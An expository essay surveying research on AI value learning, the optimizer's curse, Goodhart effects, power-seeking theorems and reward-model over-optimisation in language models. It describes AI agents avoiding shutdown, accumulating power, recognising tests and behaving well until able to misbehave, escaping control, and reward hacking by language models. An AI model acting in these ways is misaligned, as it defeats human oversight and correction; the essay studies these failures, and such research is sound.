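Both remedies also make the machine less cautious about unlikely disasters. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.001 to a plan destroying something worth a million. The expected loss is 1,000, and the machine drops the plan. If the designers rescale the possible loss from a million to 1, the expected loss is 0.001 and the machine probably goes ahead. A designer who wants the machine to take unlikely disasters seriously but ignore unlikely jackpots needs a reason to treat the two differently.

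### Why the best-looking option disappoints

So far the machine has known exactly what each action would achieve under each hypothesis. A real machine would have to estimate this, and choosing the action with the highest estimate introduces a further error. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the chosen option tends to turn out worse than estimated, even if the estimates are unbiased (right on average), because an option is more likely to be chosen if its value has been overestimated.

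In the simplest case in Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, three options are all truly worth 0, and their estimates typically miss by about 1 in either direction. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. With 30 options, the average disappointment is about 2. A machine that searches through more plans will therefore tend to overrate its chosen plan by more. The effect shrinks when the options' true values are further apart. Smith and Winkler corrected some of their figures in 2007, but this pattern still held.

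Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior over true values, which pulls high estimates down, and then choose the option with the highest adjusted value. If all the options have the same prior and their estimates are equally reliable, the same option wins with a more realistic score. If some estimates are less reliable than others, a different option can win.

A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates this with boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labelled 50. Nine others have labels that are off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and the highest of these reads 60. All nine contain 45 coins, so the box marked 60 is a worse choice than the box marked 50.

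But a chooser who can't see inside needs a prior to know that. Suppose the chooser expects the nine boxes to hold 45 coins on average. If their contents typically vary by about 3 coins, the box marked 60 probably holds about 47, and the exact box is better. If they typically vary by 15, the same box probably holds about 57, and the chooser should take it. Other readers of the essay asked where a suitable prior would come from.

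How the errors are distributed matters even more than their size. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that whether optimising a measure harms the true goal depends critically on how often the gap between them is extremely large. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas) models the measure as the goal plus an independent error, and similarly finds that hard optimisation is safe if extreme errors are very rare, but that optimising too hard is unwise if the error has heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common.

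For example, suppose that the true values of plans follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A machine estimates that one plan is worth 2 and another is worth 100. If its errors follow the same normal distribution, it should halve both estimates and choose the second plan. If its errors follow a Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails, its best guesses should be about 0.7 for the first plan and 0.02 for the second, so it should choose the first. An estimate of 100 is then much more likely to come from a huge error than from a hugely valuable plan, so it provides almost no evidence of the plan's value. A machine that wrongly assumed normal errors would still choose the second plan.

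### Would a capable machine know better?

That example contains the best defence of the uncertain machine. A machine is well calibrated if events it gives a 90 per cent probability happen about 90 per cent of the time. Such a machine would already have lowered its estimates for plans that look too good, so it could maximise expected utility without its plans systematically turning out worse than it expected. *AISC team report*, by a group at the research programme AI Safety Camp, says that with ideal beliefs about values, maximising expected utility in this way would avoid Goodhart's law as far as the machine's knowledge allowed.

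*Breaking the Optimizer's Curse* (2023) argues that any machine clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to be cautious about unfamiliar situations. An agent that has been burned by a campfire but has never seen lava would notice the heat and glow, stay back and throw in a twig rather than jump in. Similarly, a machine that is learning human values would recognise that some states of the world are unlike anything it has observed, and that its estimates of their value are unreliable. It would ignore those states or mark them down heavily until it found a safe way to learn more. According to the essay, it would gradually take a wider range of options seriously as it learned.

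There is also reason to think that unfamiliar states are usually worse, as well as harder to judge. People have spent thousands of years arranging the world to suit themselves, and evolution had already fitted them to much of it. Most large changes to a world so carefully adjusted will damage it. The garden robot could have used this idea. Its prior of 0.6 for a tidy owner didn't take into account that the grass was long. If the probability of long grass is 0.1 with a tidy owner and 0.9 with one who likes a wild garden, the probability that the owner is tidy drops to one in seven before the robot has observed anyone's behaviour.

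This kind of reasoning can protect even a good that nobody has listed. Take the machine that was about to move everything out of z for a gain of 0.14. Suppose it gives a probability of 5 per cent to the hypothesis that eliminating something long established would do harm worth 10, for reasons it doesn't understand. The expected loss is 0.5, so it won't eliminate z, although it might still reduce it. It makes this choice by maximising expected utility in the ordinary way. (*Breaking the Optimizer's Curse* also recommends a more pessimistic decision rule, but the argument from unfamiliarity doesn't need one.)

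*Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner*, a longer essay from the same side, argues that a value learner which kept acting on its own overestimates would be bad at science and engineering, and that this would limit the harm it could do. If that is right, the machines most able to carry out an extreme plan are also the most likely to recognise that its value is overestimated.

The argument needs a particular kind of prior. It must give real weight to harms that the machine can't describe, and the amount matters. In the example, the machine spares z if it gives the unknown harm a probability of 5 per cent and eliminates z if it gives 1 per cent. Ordinary life provides little evidence about which figure is right, because the two differ only about situations that haven't occurred. *AISC team report* makes a related point about why the ideal beliefs are out of reach. The best-scoring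 actions usually lie far from the cases on which designers have good data, so the machine always depends heavily on its prior about how reliable its proxy is. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, had once written that Bayesian reasoning defeats the selection error behind the optimiser's curse. He withdrew the claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*

The prior must also give more weight to unfamiliar states being terrible than to their being wonderful, because the two hypotheses would cancel out if they had equal probability and equal stakes. People have already shaped the world to suit themselves, which is a good reason to expect random changes to be bad, but a weaker reason to distrust changes that a capable planner has chosen for their benefits. Smallpox had existed for thousands of years before it was eradicated, and hardly anyone wants it back. A prior strong enough to block every unprecedented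 change would have blocked its eradication. To allow exceptions, the prior would need to include some way to recognise them.

Finally, the machine must be able to tell when a state is unfamiliar. If it has no representation of z, a world without z looks normal to it, and its caution about strange outcomes never applies. Better representations of the world would reduce this problem, and a very capable machine would presumably have them. But a machine becomes good at science because experiments contradict its bad predictions. Such feedback would soon correct a machine that underestimates lava, whereas one that underestimates z could correctly predict every physical result of its plan and, if nobody objected, never observe anything to suggest that the plan had been a mistake.

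## Does a longer horizon make the danger worse?

In the earlier example, the machine that was unsure how quickly returns diminish spent nothing on an unlikely hypothesis until it had about 130,000 units of resources, and then spent every further unit on it. If resources grow by 5 per cent a year, one unit becomes 130,000 in about 241 years. With the same beliefs, a machine that plans ten years ahead would never spend anything on that hypothesis, but one that plans a thousand years ahead would eventually spend nearly everything on it.

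A long horizon might be dangerous for two more general reasons. Small errors in the objective can add up, and resources and continued operation become more useful to the machine. The adding up does no harm by itself, because a machine that gives people 99.9 per cent of the attainable utility every year still gives them 99.9 per cent after a thousand years. A longer horizon does harm when it changes which plan scores best.

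### Mistaking means for ends

Suppose Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) points out that an assistant has to know which is true. If she eats them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream, but if it thinks she enjoys them, it will cook them more often. People's choices reflect both what they value and what they expect to lead to it, and standard methods of learning rewards from choices conflate the two.

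Marklund and colleagues show how much damage this can do in a world with only three states. The agent's reward per step is 0 in the common state, −1 in the middle state and a large number M in the goal state. In the common and middle states, it can stay or try to move on. An attempt to move from the common state to the middle state succeeds with a small probability ε. Moving on from the middle state always leads to the goal, and the agent then always returns to the common state, where it usually waits a long time.

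Let M be 20 and ε be 0.01. A round trip then takes 102 steps on average and yields a reward of 19. Now suppose a proxy wrongly assigns the middle state a reward of 1 but assigns the correct rewards to the other two states.

| Plan | True reward per step | Proxy reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Keep making round trips | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Go to the middle state and stay there | −1 | 1 |

The proxy is wrong by only 2 points on a scale that goes up to 20. Yet an agent that maximises it goes to the middle state and stays there, and no plan has a lower true average.

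The general result uses the value of a state, meaning the reward the agent can expect from there onwards if it follows the best plan, compared with that plan's long-run average. If the common state has a value of 0, the middle state has a value of about 18.6 and the goal about 19.8. The middle state therefore has the lowest reward but nearly the highest value. Marklund and colleagues say that a proxy conflates reward and value if, apart from its scale and starting point, it equals

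(1 − β) × reward + β × value

for some β above 0 and no greater than 1. Their Theorem 1 covers any minimum level of β, however small. If M is large enough and ε small enough, every plan that maximises such a proxy has the worst possible true average, −1. When β is at least 0.1, their proof shows that an M above 900 and an ε below 1/30 are enough.

Theorem 2 shows how the confusion arises. A person compares pairs of single steps from the same starting point and judges each step partly by the value of the state it leads to, but the learning method assumes that she counts only the rewards along the way. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't help, because with unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward equals her value function plus a constant. The machine then treats every means entirely as an end. In the three-state world, Theorem 3 shows that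 an agent trained on the learned reward stays in the middle state whenever M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is only about 1.01 when ε is 0.01.

Theorems 1 and 3 apply only to this one world, and Marklund and colleagues expect their exact definition of conflation to be too strict for real learned rewards. They expect problems more generally when very rewarding states are hard to revisit and some state with high value but low reward is easy to stay in. The video game *Montezuma's Revenge* fits that description, because a player must climb a ladder to get a key. An agent with a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

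Their other cases are hypothetical. One is an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask such patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, and then for longer and longer. A system that had learned to treat the short exercise as a goal in itself might repeat it indefinitely, particularly since a cured patient would stop coming. Another is a machine whose owner wants it to shut down. If it gets some reward for each step towards shutting down, it may keep taking such steps without ever shutting down.

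### What the deadline changes

The theorems use average reward over an endless future. Adding a deadline to the three-state example shows the effect of the horizon. In this invented version, the agent starts in the middle state, M is still 20, and the proxy still gives a reward of 1 per step there. If the agent spends n steps in the middle state before moving to the goal, its proxy reward is 20 + n, but its true reward is 20 − n. Because getting back from the goal takes so long, the agent maximises its proxy reward by waiting until the last moment to move there.

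| Total steps | Steps in the middle state | Proxy total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 21 | 19 |
| 11 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| 21 | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| 101 | 100 | 120 | −80 |

Every row uses the same proxy. Its error does no harm with a two-step deadline, because the agent still does exactly what it should, but it does a great deal of harm with a deadline of 101 steps.

Discounting can make the change sudden. Suppose there is no deadline, the agent discounts each later step by a factor γ, and the return journey is slow enough to ignore. The agent moves to the goal at once if γ is below 0.95 and never moves if γ is above 0.95. Near that threshold, making the agent slightly more patient can lower the true discounted total from about 18 to about −20. Someone who had tested only the less patient agent would have seen nothing wrong.

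Uncertainty doesn't necessarily prevent this. In the endless version with ε at 0.01, a machine might be 93 per cent sure of the true rewards and give the other 7 per cent to the hypothesis that each state's reward equals its value. Under that hypothesis, the middle state would be worth 18.6 per step. Averaging over the two hypotheses gives the middle state a reward of about 0.37 per step, whereas round trips earn about 0.20. If nobody corrects the machine and it expects no more evidence, it stays in the middle state forever, although it is nearly certain that this is the worst thing it could do.

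But a long horizon also gives this machine a much stronger reason to find out what people want, as Shah argued. Learning this would be worth about 1.1 points per step to it on average, or over a million points in a million steps. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, makes the same point with the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. A genie that knew it might have misunderstood him could have asked whether he meant to include food. Asking is the best reply to the three-state example, provided the answer can settle what the person wants. Asking people to compare more single steps wouldn't settle it for a machine that misreads such comparisons. Marklund and Van Roy have proposed a model of choice that allows a machine to learn rewards and values separately, but it would have to do so very accurately, because Theorem 1 shows that even slight confusion between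 the two can be dangerous.

### Why patience makes power useful

A machine that plans further ahead also has more use for money, energy and its own survival. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this idea into mathematics. They consider an agent that moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. They define the power of a state s as

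POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

where R(s) is the reward in that state, V(s) is the best discounted total the agent can get starting there, and E averages over possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for already being there, which the agent can't affect, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Power in this sense is the ability to do well under many different goals.

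If every state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, because that is the average of the higher of two draws.

An invented example shows the part played by the discount factor. An agent can shut down, or step into a corridor with nine rooms off it and then spend the rest of time in whichever room it likes. The rewards for shutdown, the corridor and each room are independent draws between 0 and 1. The probability that the agent prefers the corridor to shutting down is

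0.5 + 0.4γ

An agent with γ at 0 looks only one step ahead, so it compares shutdown with the corridor and is equally likely to prefer either. As γ approaches 1, the corridor hardly matters, and the agent avoids shutdown unless shutdown is better than the best of nine rooms, which has a probability of 10 per cent.

Turner and colleagues' proof works by swapping rewards between states, so it doesn't need rewards to be evenly spread. If the futures available after one choice include a copy of those available after another, swapping the rewards of matching states turns any reward function that favours the smaller set into one that favours the larger. At least half of the rearrangements of any reward function therefore favour the larger set. This holds at every discount rate, but few environments have the necessary symmetry. A version for agents that maximise only their long-run average reward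 covers many more environments. Such agents tend not to end up in any given resting state, so they tend to avoid shutdown, which is a resting state they can't leave.

The results concern perfectly optimal agents that can see the whole state of a finite world. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that very patient agents would gather resources at others' expense. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) does not require optimality. It proves a similar tendency for any decision-maker whose choice can be redirected from one outcome to another by changing a setting, such as its utility function. *The Veto Variable* also cites a 2023 result by Krakovna and Kramar that an agent that learns its goal in training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation, if that goal is just one of those that would have fitted its training.

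### When the machine doesn't know its own goal

In these theorems, the average over goals represents the uncertainty of an onlooker who doesn't know the machine's goal. A machine that is learning people's preferences is itself uncertain which goal to pursue, so it has its own reason to take the average.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, studied an assistance game in which the human reveals the true reward function at some later time, and the machine can't learn anything about it before then. They proved that a plan's value to the machine has two parts: the reward it expects to collect while waiting, averaged over the possible goals, and the discounted POWER of the state it will be in when it learns the true reward function. The less the machine discounts the future, the more POWER matters, and when γ is 1 only POWER matters.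 For this machine, seeking power is the optimal plan, and showing this doesn't require counting how many reward functions favour it.

A longer horizon can be a good thing, because a more patient machine is less willing to gamble on a guess about what people want. Suppose a machine will learn in ten years whether people want x or y, which it thinks equally likely. It can irreversibly commit to one now and be useful every year from then on if it guessed right, but never if it guessed wrong. Or it can do nothing for ten years and then certainly be useful every year. If γ is the machine's yearly discount factor, waiting is better when γ¹⁰ is more than 0.5, which means γ must be above about 0.93.

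*Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) describes a desired behaviour in which an agent starts on an ambitious plan but pauses to get more information about the reward before any step that would destroy its options. Turner and colleagues tested an agent that was penalised for changing its ability to pursue other goals. In one small grid world, the agent could reach its target faster by pushing a crate into a corner, from which nobody could move it. The penalised agent avoided this, and beat an ordinary agent on 78 per cent of 1,000 randomly drawn goals that it learned only later. In a second world, where the danger was bumping into a person, it won only 49 per cent of the time.

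A machine can preserve its options by leaving a crate where it is, but also by taking control of a power station. A simple calculation suggests that uncertainty can even make gathering resources more attractive. A machine could either produce one unit a year of whatever people want, or spend its first ten years expanding and then produce two units a year. If it already knows what people want, expanding produces more in total when its horizon is longer than 20 years. If it will learn what they want only after ten years, anything it produces before then is a guess, so it loses less by expanding.

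| Equally likely goals during the first ten years | Expanding pays if the horizon is longer than |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20 years |
| 2 | 15 years |
| 10 | 11 years |

This inference goes beyond the theorem, and it assumes that the extra resources would be useful for every goal and that nobody minds. But Turner and colleagues do warn that a machine seeking its own POWER in a world it shares with people might stop them from correcting it, or move too far away for them to reach easily. A machine could therefore avoid irreversible changes while accumulating the means to make them later.

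### Goals that are never quite finished

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that giving a machine a limited goal may not stop it from accumulating resources. A machine with the goal of making a million paper clips could never be certain that it had finished, so it could go on counting them, making spares and building better instruments forever to remove ever smaller doubts. A deadline would at least end the checking.

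The argument assumes that checking uses up nothing the machine cares about. Suppose success has a utility of 1, each check halves the machine's remaining doubt, and each check uses resources worth 0.0001 to people. A machine that starts with a 10 per cent doubt and takes those resources into account will stop after nine checks. If success were worth a thousand times as much, because the benefits would last a thousand times as long, the machine would make about ten more checks. A machine whose objective contains only paper clips has no reason to stop, but one that has learned what else people could do with the resources has little reason to check endlessly.

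### Is power really useful for most goals?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow argues that philosophers have exaggerated how much can be predicted about an agent whose goals are unknown. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, with randomly chosen desires. In a one-off decision between any two options, she is equally likely to prefer either, partly because her desires may be about the actions themselves. For example, if she most wants to calculate the digits of pi, she may not want to stop to seize the world's computers.

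Gallow finds that Sia tends to be biased towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires in many simple cases, and towards choices that lead to more choices later. But he finds no general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement. He shows that more choices can mean less safety with an example in which Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same offer again. Most of the plans open to her begin with a round of roulette, so she will probably play. He adds that a world without people might give her fewer choices, since thinking beings tend to force decisions on one another.

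Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a similar objection to Turner's theorems about optimal agents. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the machine counts sheep and can never leave. If the network is big enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. If machines would go there, designers have an easy way to make them safe. If they wouldn't, because the states in Dreamland are so alike, then counting states doesn't reveal much about what machines will do. Thorstad also points out that a trained machine acts on the goal it has, not on rearrangements of that goal. Turner and colleagues accept part of this, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

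Some of the idea survives these objections. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines power by the range of probabilities an agent can give to different outcomes. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first extends the range in every direction, as extra money or energy might, the agent will almost certainly choose it and will accept some risk to get it. Survival usually gives an agent more power than destruction, because a surviving agent can generally get the same result by doing nothing. But real choices nearly always open some possibilities and close others, so there may be no fact about which option gives more power. Tarsney concludes that the idea is most predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power.

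The objection to random goals is weaker when applied to a machine that is uncertain about people's preferences, because that machine does average over possible goals. But it averages over what people might want, and nearly everyone wants to keep some control over their own life. A competent machine should soon learn that people object to machines taking their resources, and lower its estimate of what those resources are worth.

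A longer horizon increases both the gain from expanding and the harm to people. For the machine that knows its goal, expanding gains T − 20 units over T years. If it treats people's objections as a single harm of 100, expansion is worthwhile once T exceeds 120. If it accounts for people's continuing loss of 1 unit every year, expansion is never worthwhile, however long the horizon. Russell's broad definition of preferences helps here, since people who care about the distant future presumably also care about who will be running it.

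That protection can fail if the objective is unbounded. If production grew by 5 per cent a year while the yearly harm stayed the same, production would eventually outweigh the harm. Thorstad uses the term "rapid swamping" for goals whose achievable value would outweigh the harm of disempowering humanity, and he sees little evidence that developers will build machines with such goals. He may be right about goals that developers choose deliberately. But a machine that averages over many hypotheses could end up with such a goal without anybody choosing it, if one of the hypotheses combines growing benefits with a fixed harm.

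### The case for banning long-term planners

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Russell use arguments of this kind to recommend that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. They define a long-term planning agent as a system that prefers whichever plan it expects to serve its goal better over a long period. If such an agent maximises reward and people might one day withhold that reward, it has a strong incentive to remove them from the process if it gets the opportunity. They argue that other long-term planning agents have similar incentives to deceive people and escape their control.

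Gallow's and Thorstad's objections are reasons not to treat those incentives as a general law. But the proposed ban applies only to very capable agents, which are the most likely to have the chance of near-absolute power that Tarsney considers important. A capable assistant that planned centuries ahead on people's behalf would seem to fall under the ban, even if it had started out uncertain about what they wanted. Russell's support for the ban suggests that he wouldn't want anyone to build a highly capable long-term planner before its safety had been established, though it doesn't mean that he has given up on machines that are uncertain about human preferences.

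Cohen and colleagues doubt that tests could establish it. An agent that plans far ahead might recognise a test and behave well until it had a real opportunity to misbehave, and a test that gave it such an opportunity would itself be dangerous. This is a serious problem for certifying a very capable agent, but less of one for studying how learned objectives fail, because an agent stuck at the top of a ladder does not hide the failure.

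## What have experiments with learned objectives found?

Researchers have measured over-optimisation most carefully in language models. Developers usually show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and use the replies to train a reward model, a neural network that scores answers. They then optimise the language model to earn high scores. Like a value learner's estimate, the reward model is a proxy learned from people's choices, but it normally gives a single score with no measure of uncertainty.

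### Pushing a learned score too far

Checking every stage of this process with human judges would be very expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model had 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from those labels.

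Gao and colleagues optimised against the proxies in two ways. Best-of-n sampling takes n answers from a language model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning trains the language model itself to produce answers with higher proxy scores. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the optimised model and the original. This is larger when the optimised model's answers are less like the original's. The gold score followed these formulas:

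best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how quickly optimisation helps at first, and β how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, the gold score would peak at about 1,400 sampled answers and return to its starting level at about 200 billion. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the original model, because each training step starts from the model produced by the previous one.

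Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then held for up to 60,000. Proxies that were larger or trained on more data led to better gold scores, though those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model reached its peak gold score at almost the same d as a smaller one, which is mildly reassuring, but the study compared only two sizes.

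A small amount of light-tailed random error in a proxy would make the gold score rise less than the proxy score, but would never make it fall. The gold score did fall, so the errors in these proxies must have heavier tails or some more systematic cause.

Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model, but they still over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements standing in for the truth. Correcting for answer length did not fix the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

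### Several judges instead of one

Researchers often train several reward models, called an ensemble, and treat disagreement between them as uncertainty. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three rules for combining the models' scores. The first takes the average, the second the lowest score, and the third subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average, so disagreement lowers the result. The scores in this table are invented, and the last column subtracts half the variance.

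| Answer | Scores from five reward models | Average | Lowest | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Flawed, and one model detects it | 3, 3, 3, 3, −2 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Flawed, and no model detects it | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If only the first two answers are available, averaging picks the flawed one and the cautious rules pick the sound one. If all three are available, every rule picks the third, whose flaw no model detects.

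Coste and colleagues used five-member ensembles and a gold model with 7 billion parameters. They also ran tests with a quarter of the training labels wrong, to imitate disagreement among human judges. In best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 answers, neither cautious rule led to over-optimisation, but averaging the members' scores did when the labels were noisy. Compared with a typical single model, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but prevented it only when combined with a small penalty for departing from the original language model.

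Those ensemble members all started from the same pretrained language model and were trained on the same comparisons. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, made their ensembles more varied and used human preference data. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, then turned each one into five reward models for every task. This gave 25 reward models for each size and task, which were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two reward models built from different pretrained models each picked the best of 16 answers, they picked different answers more than half the time on two of the tasks.

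That variety helped in a test of summarising Reddit posts. An automatic evaluator rated the summaries chosen by a single large reward model better than the original language model's summaries 85.3 per cent of the time. This rose to 87.3 per cent for ensembles with shared pretraining and 90 per cent for ensembles with separate pretraining.

Even the most varied ensembles of reward models failed to prevent five kinds of reward hacking by language models. In the preference data, about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected assistant answers were lists. After training, about half the answers were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied twice as much from the original. When the goal was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. All the ensemble members rewarded these changes, so disagreement between them could not be used to detect the problem.

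### Why the judges make the same mistake

Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to represent uncertainty well near the cases that were hard to decide in training, but underestimate it far from the training data. Suppose people have compared summaries of two to four sentences and slightly preferred the longer ones. Five reward models might learn that each extra sentence adds 0.9, 0.95, 1, 1.05 or 1.1 points. At 20 sentences their average score is 20, and a penalty of half the variance takes off only 1 point. The penalised score keeps rising until the summary is 200 sentences long. The five scores spread further apart as summaries get longer, but they all keep rising when they should be falling.

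Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate the error that all judges share from the errors that differ between them. Averaging reduces the second kind but leaves the first untouched. If the judges' errors are equally large and have an average correlation of ρ, then J judges are worth only

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, five judges are worth about 1.7 and a hundred are worth 1.98. No number of them is worth more than 2.

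Their scores also can't reveal the shared error, because an ensemble's uncertainty estimate reflects only the differences between its members. If every judge overrates an answer by 3 points, the scores are the same as if the answer were 3 points better and the judges were right. This resembles the failure of the machine that sacrificed a good none of its hypotheses mentioned.

More searching gives the shared error more chances to matter. Afrin and Shihab prove that, if extreme errors are rare enough, the expected loss from letting the ensemble choose among K answers is at most

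2√(2v log K)

where v measures the error that remains after averaging. The bound grows slowly, by about 41 per cent between 100 answers and 10,000, but it has no ceiling. Finding the shared error requires some outside measure of quality. If that measure is another model, random noise in its judgements looks exactly like an error shared by the whole ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues met a related difficulty, since an evaluator that had learned from the same preference data as the ensembles detected less reward hacking than one that had not.

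### How much optimisation the evidence can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data. If M is the number of comparisons and K is now the Kullback-Leibler divergence allowed between the optimised model and the original, the gain grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K})

The logarithm arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the most anyone could do with the comparisons is find the best of those answers. If the answers' values are independent draws from a normal distribution, the best of n draws improves only as √(2 log n).

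The tests used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxy models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula, which uses √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, explained about 95 to 99 per cent of the variation in peak gold scores, although log M without the square root often did nearly as well. Increasing M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) by 40 per cent. Doubling √(log M) from its value at 300,000 comparisons would take about 8 × 10²¹ comparisons.

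To make full use of more optimisation without risking over-optimisation, K should rise linearly with log M, so each equal increase in K requires multiplying the data by the same factor. A machine whose power to optimise grows faster than its evidence therefore risks over-optimising. The theory assumes that learning the value of one answer reveals nothing about another, and a machine that understood the reasons for people's choices might do better. However, the proxies in the experiment could generalise from one prompt to another, and they still followed the curve. Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written. They did not use human judges or train a language model against the proxies.

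Other recent papers try to improve how systems respond to uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) gives less weight to rewards when either the learned model or the human labels are uncertain. It reports 93.6 per cent fewer cases of reward hacking in small grid worlds. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a penalty to best-of-n sampling and looks for a measure of uncertainty that identifies answers unlike the training data, where ensembles are weakest.

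Such penalties are a design choice and don't follow from uncertainty alone. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) shows that one standard way of treating choice as Bayesian inference raises the score of an uncertain answer. Planning for an adversary lowers the score by the same amount if the uncertainty follows a normal distribution. An answer with an average score of 2 and a variance of 4 could count as 4 under the first approach and 0 under the second.

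### Do today's systems have calibrated uncertainty?

Hahami and colleagues point out that an ordinary reward model provides no measure of its uncertainty, and that its training data often lack the information needed for one. The label is the same whether a judge is 51 per cent or 99 per cent sure that an answer is better. An ensemble of reward models gives only a rough estimate of uncertainty. With five members, the typical error in the measured variance is about 71 per cent, even if the members' scores follow a normal distribution.

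*RewardUQ* (2026) compares the accuracy and calibration of reward models that report a range around each score. For example, if a model gives a 90 per cent probability to its choice in each of 100 comparisons and is right in 70, its calibration error is 20 percentage points. The size of the model and the network it started from mattered most, and the paper suggests that most earlier projects could have done better by starting from a network already tuned to judge answers. These tests use comparisons for which labels exist, so a good result is weak evidence of how a model will perform on answers unlike any that people have judged.

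Training can bring models closer to Bayesian behaviour in narrow tasks. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) tested language models on recommending flights after a few observations. Models trained on the correct recommendations fell short of Bayesian behaviour, but those trained on the outputs of an ideal Bayesian model came close. The middle layers of the latter encoded quantities from Bayes' rule, which the models partly relied on when choosing. The method requires an ideal Bayesian model to copy, which nobody has for human preferences in general. The argument that a capable machine would discount its own overestimates may still be right about future machines, but current reward models give it little support.

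### An assistance game in Minecraft

Assistance games build uncertainty about the goal into the problem. Until recently, researchers had solved them only in toy settings, usually with about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one in the video game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, each a different house. A person and an assistant build the house together by placing and breaking blocks, but only the person sees the plan. Their shared score rises by 1 for each correct action on a block and falls by 1 for each incorrect one.

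PPO, a popular reinforcement-learning method, at first learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early guesses lowered the score. The best version built 7 per cent of the house, partly because Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded the assistant only for its own actions. They warn that this reward could be dangerous, since an assistant might stop the person from acting so that it can do the work itself.

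AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from acting on the prediction. A neural network uses the game so far to estimate the probability of each type of block at each position and to predict the person's next action. A search procedure then tries out sequences of actions and scores them by their average reward over the possible houses. The procedure is adapted from AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go. This assistant built 27 per cent of the house and cut the simulated person's actions from 200 to 158.

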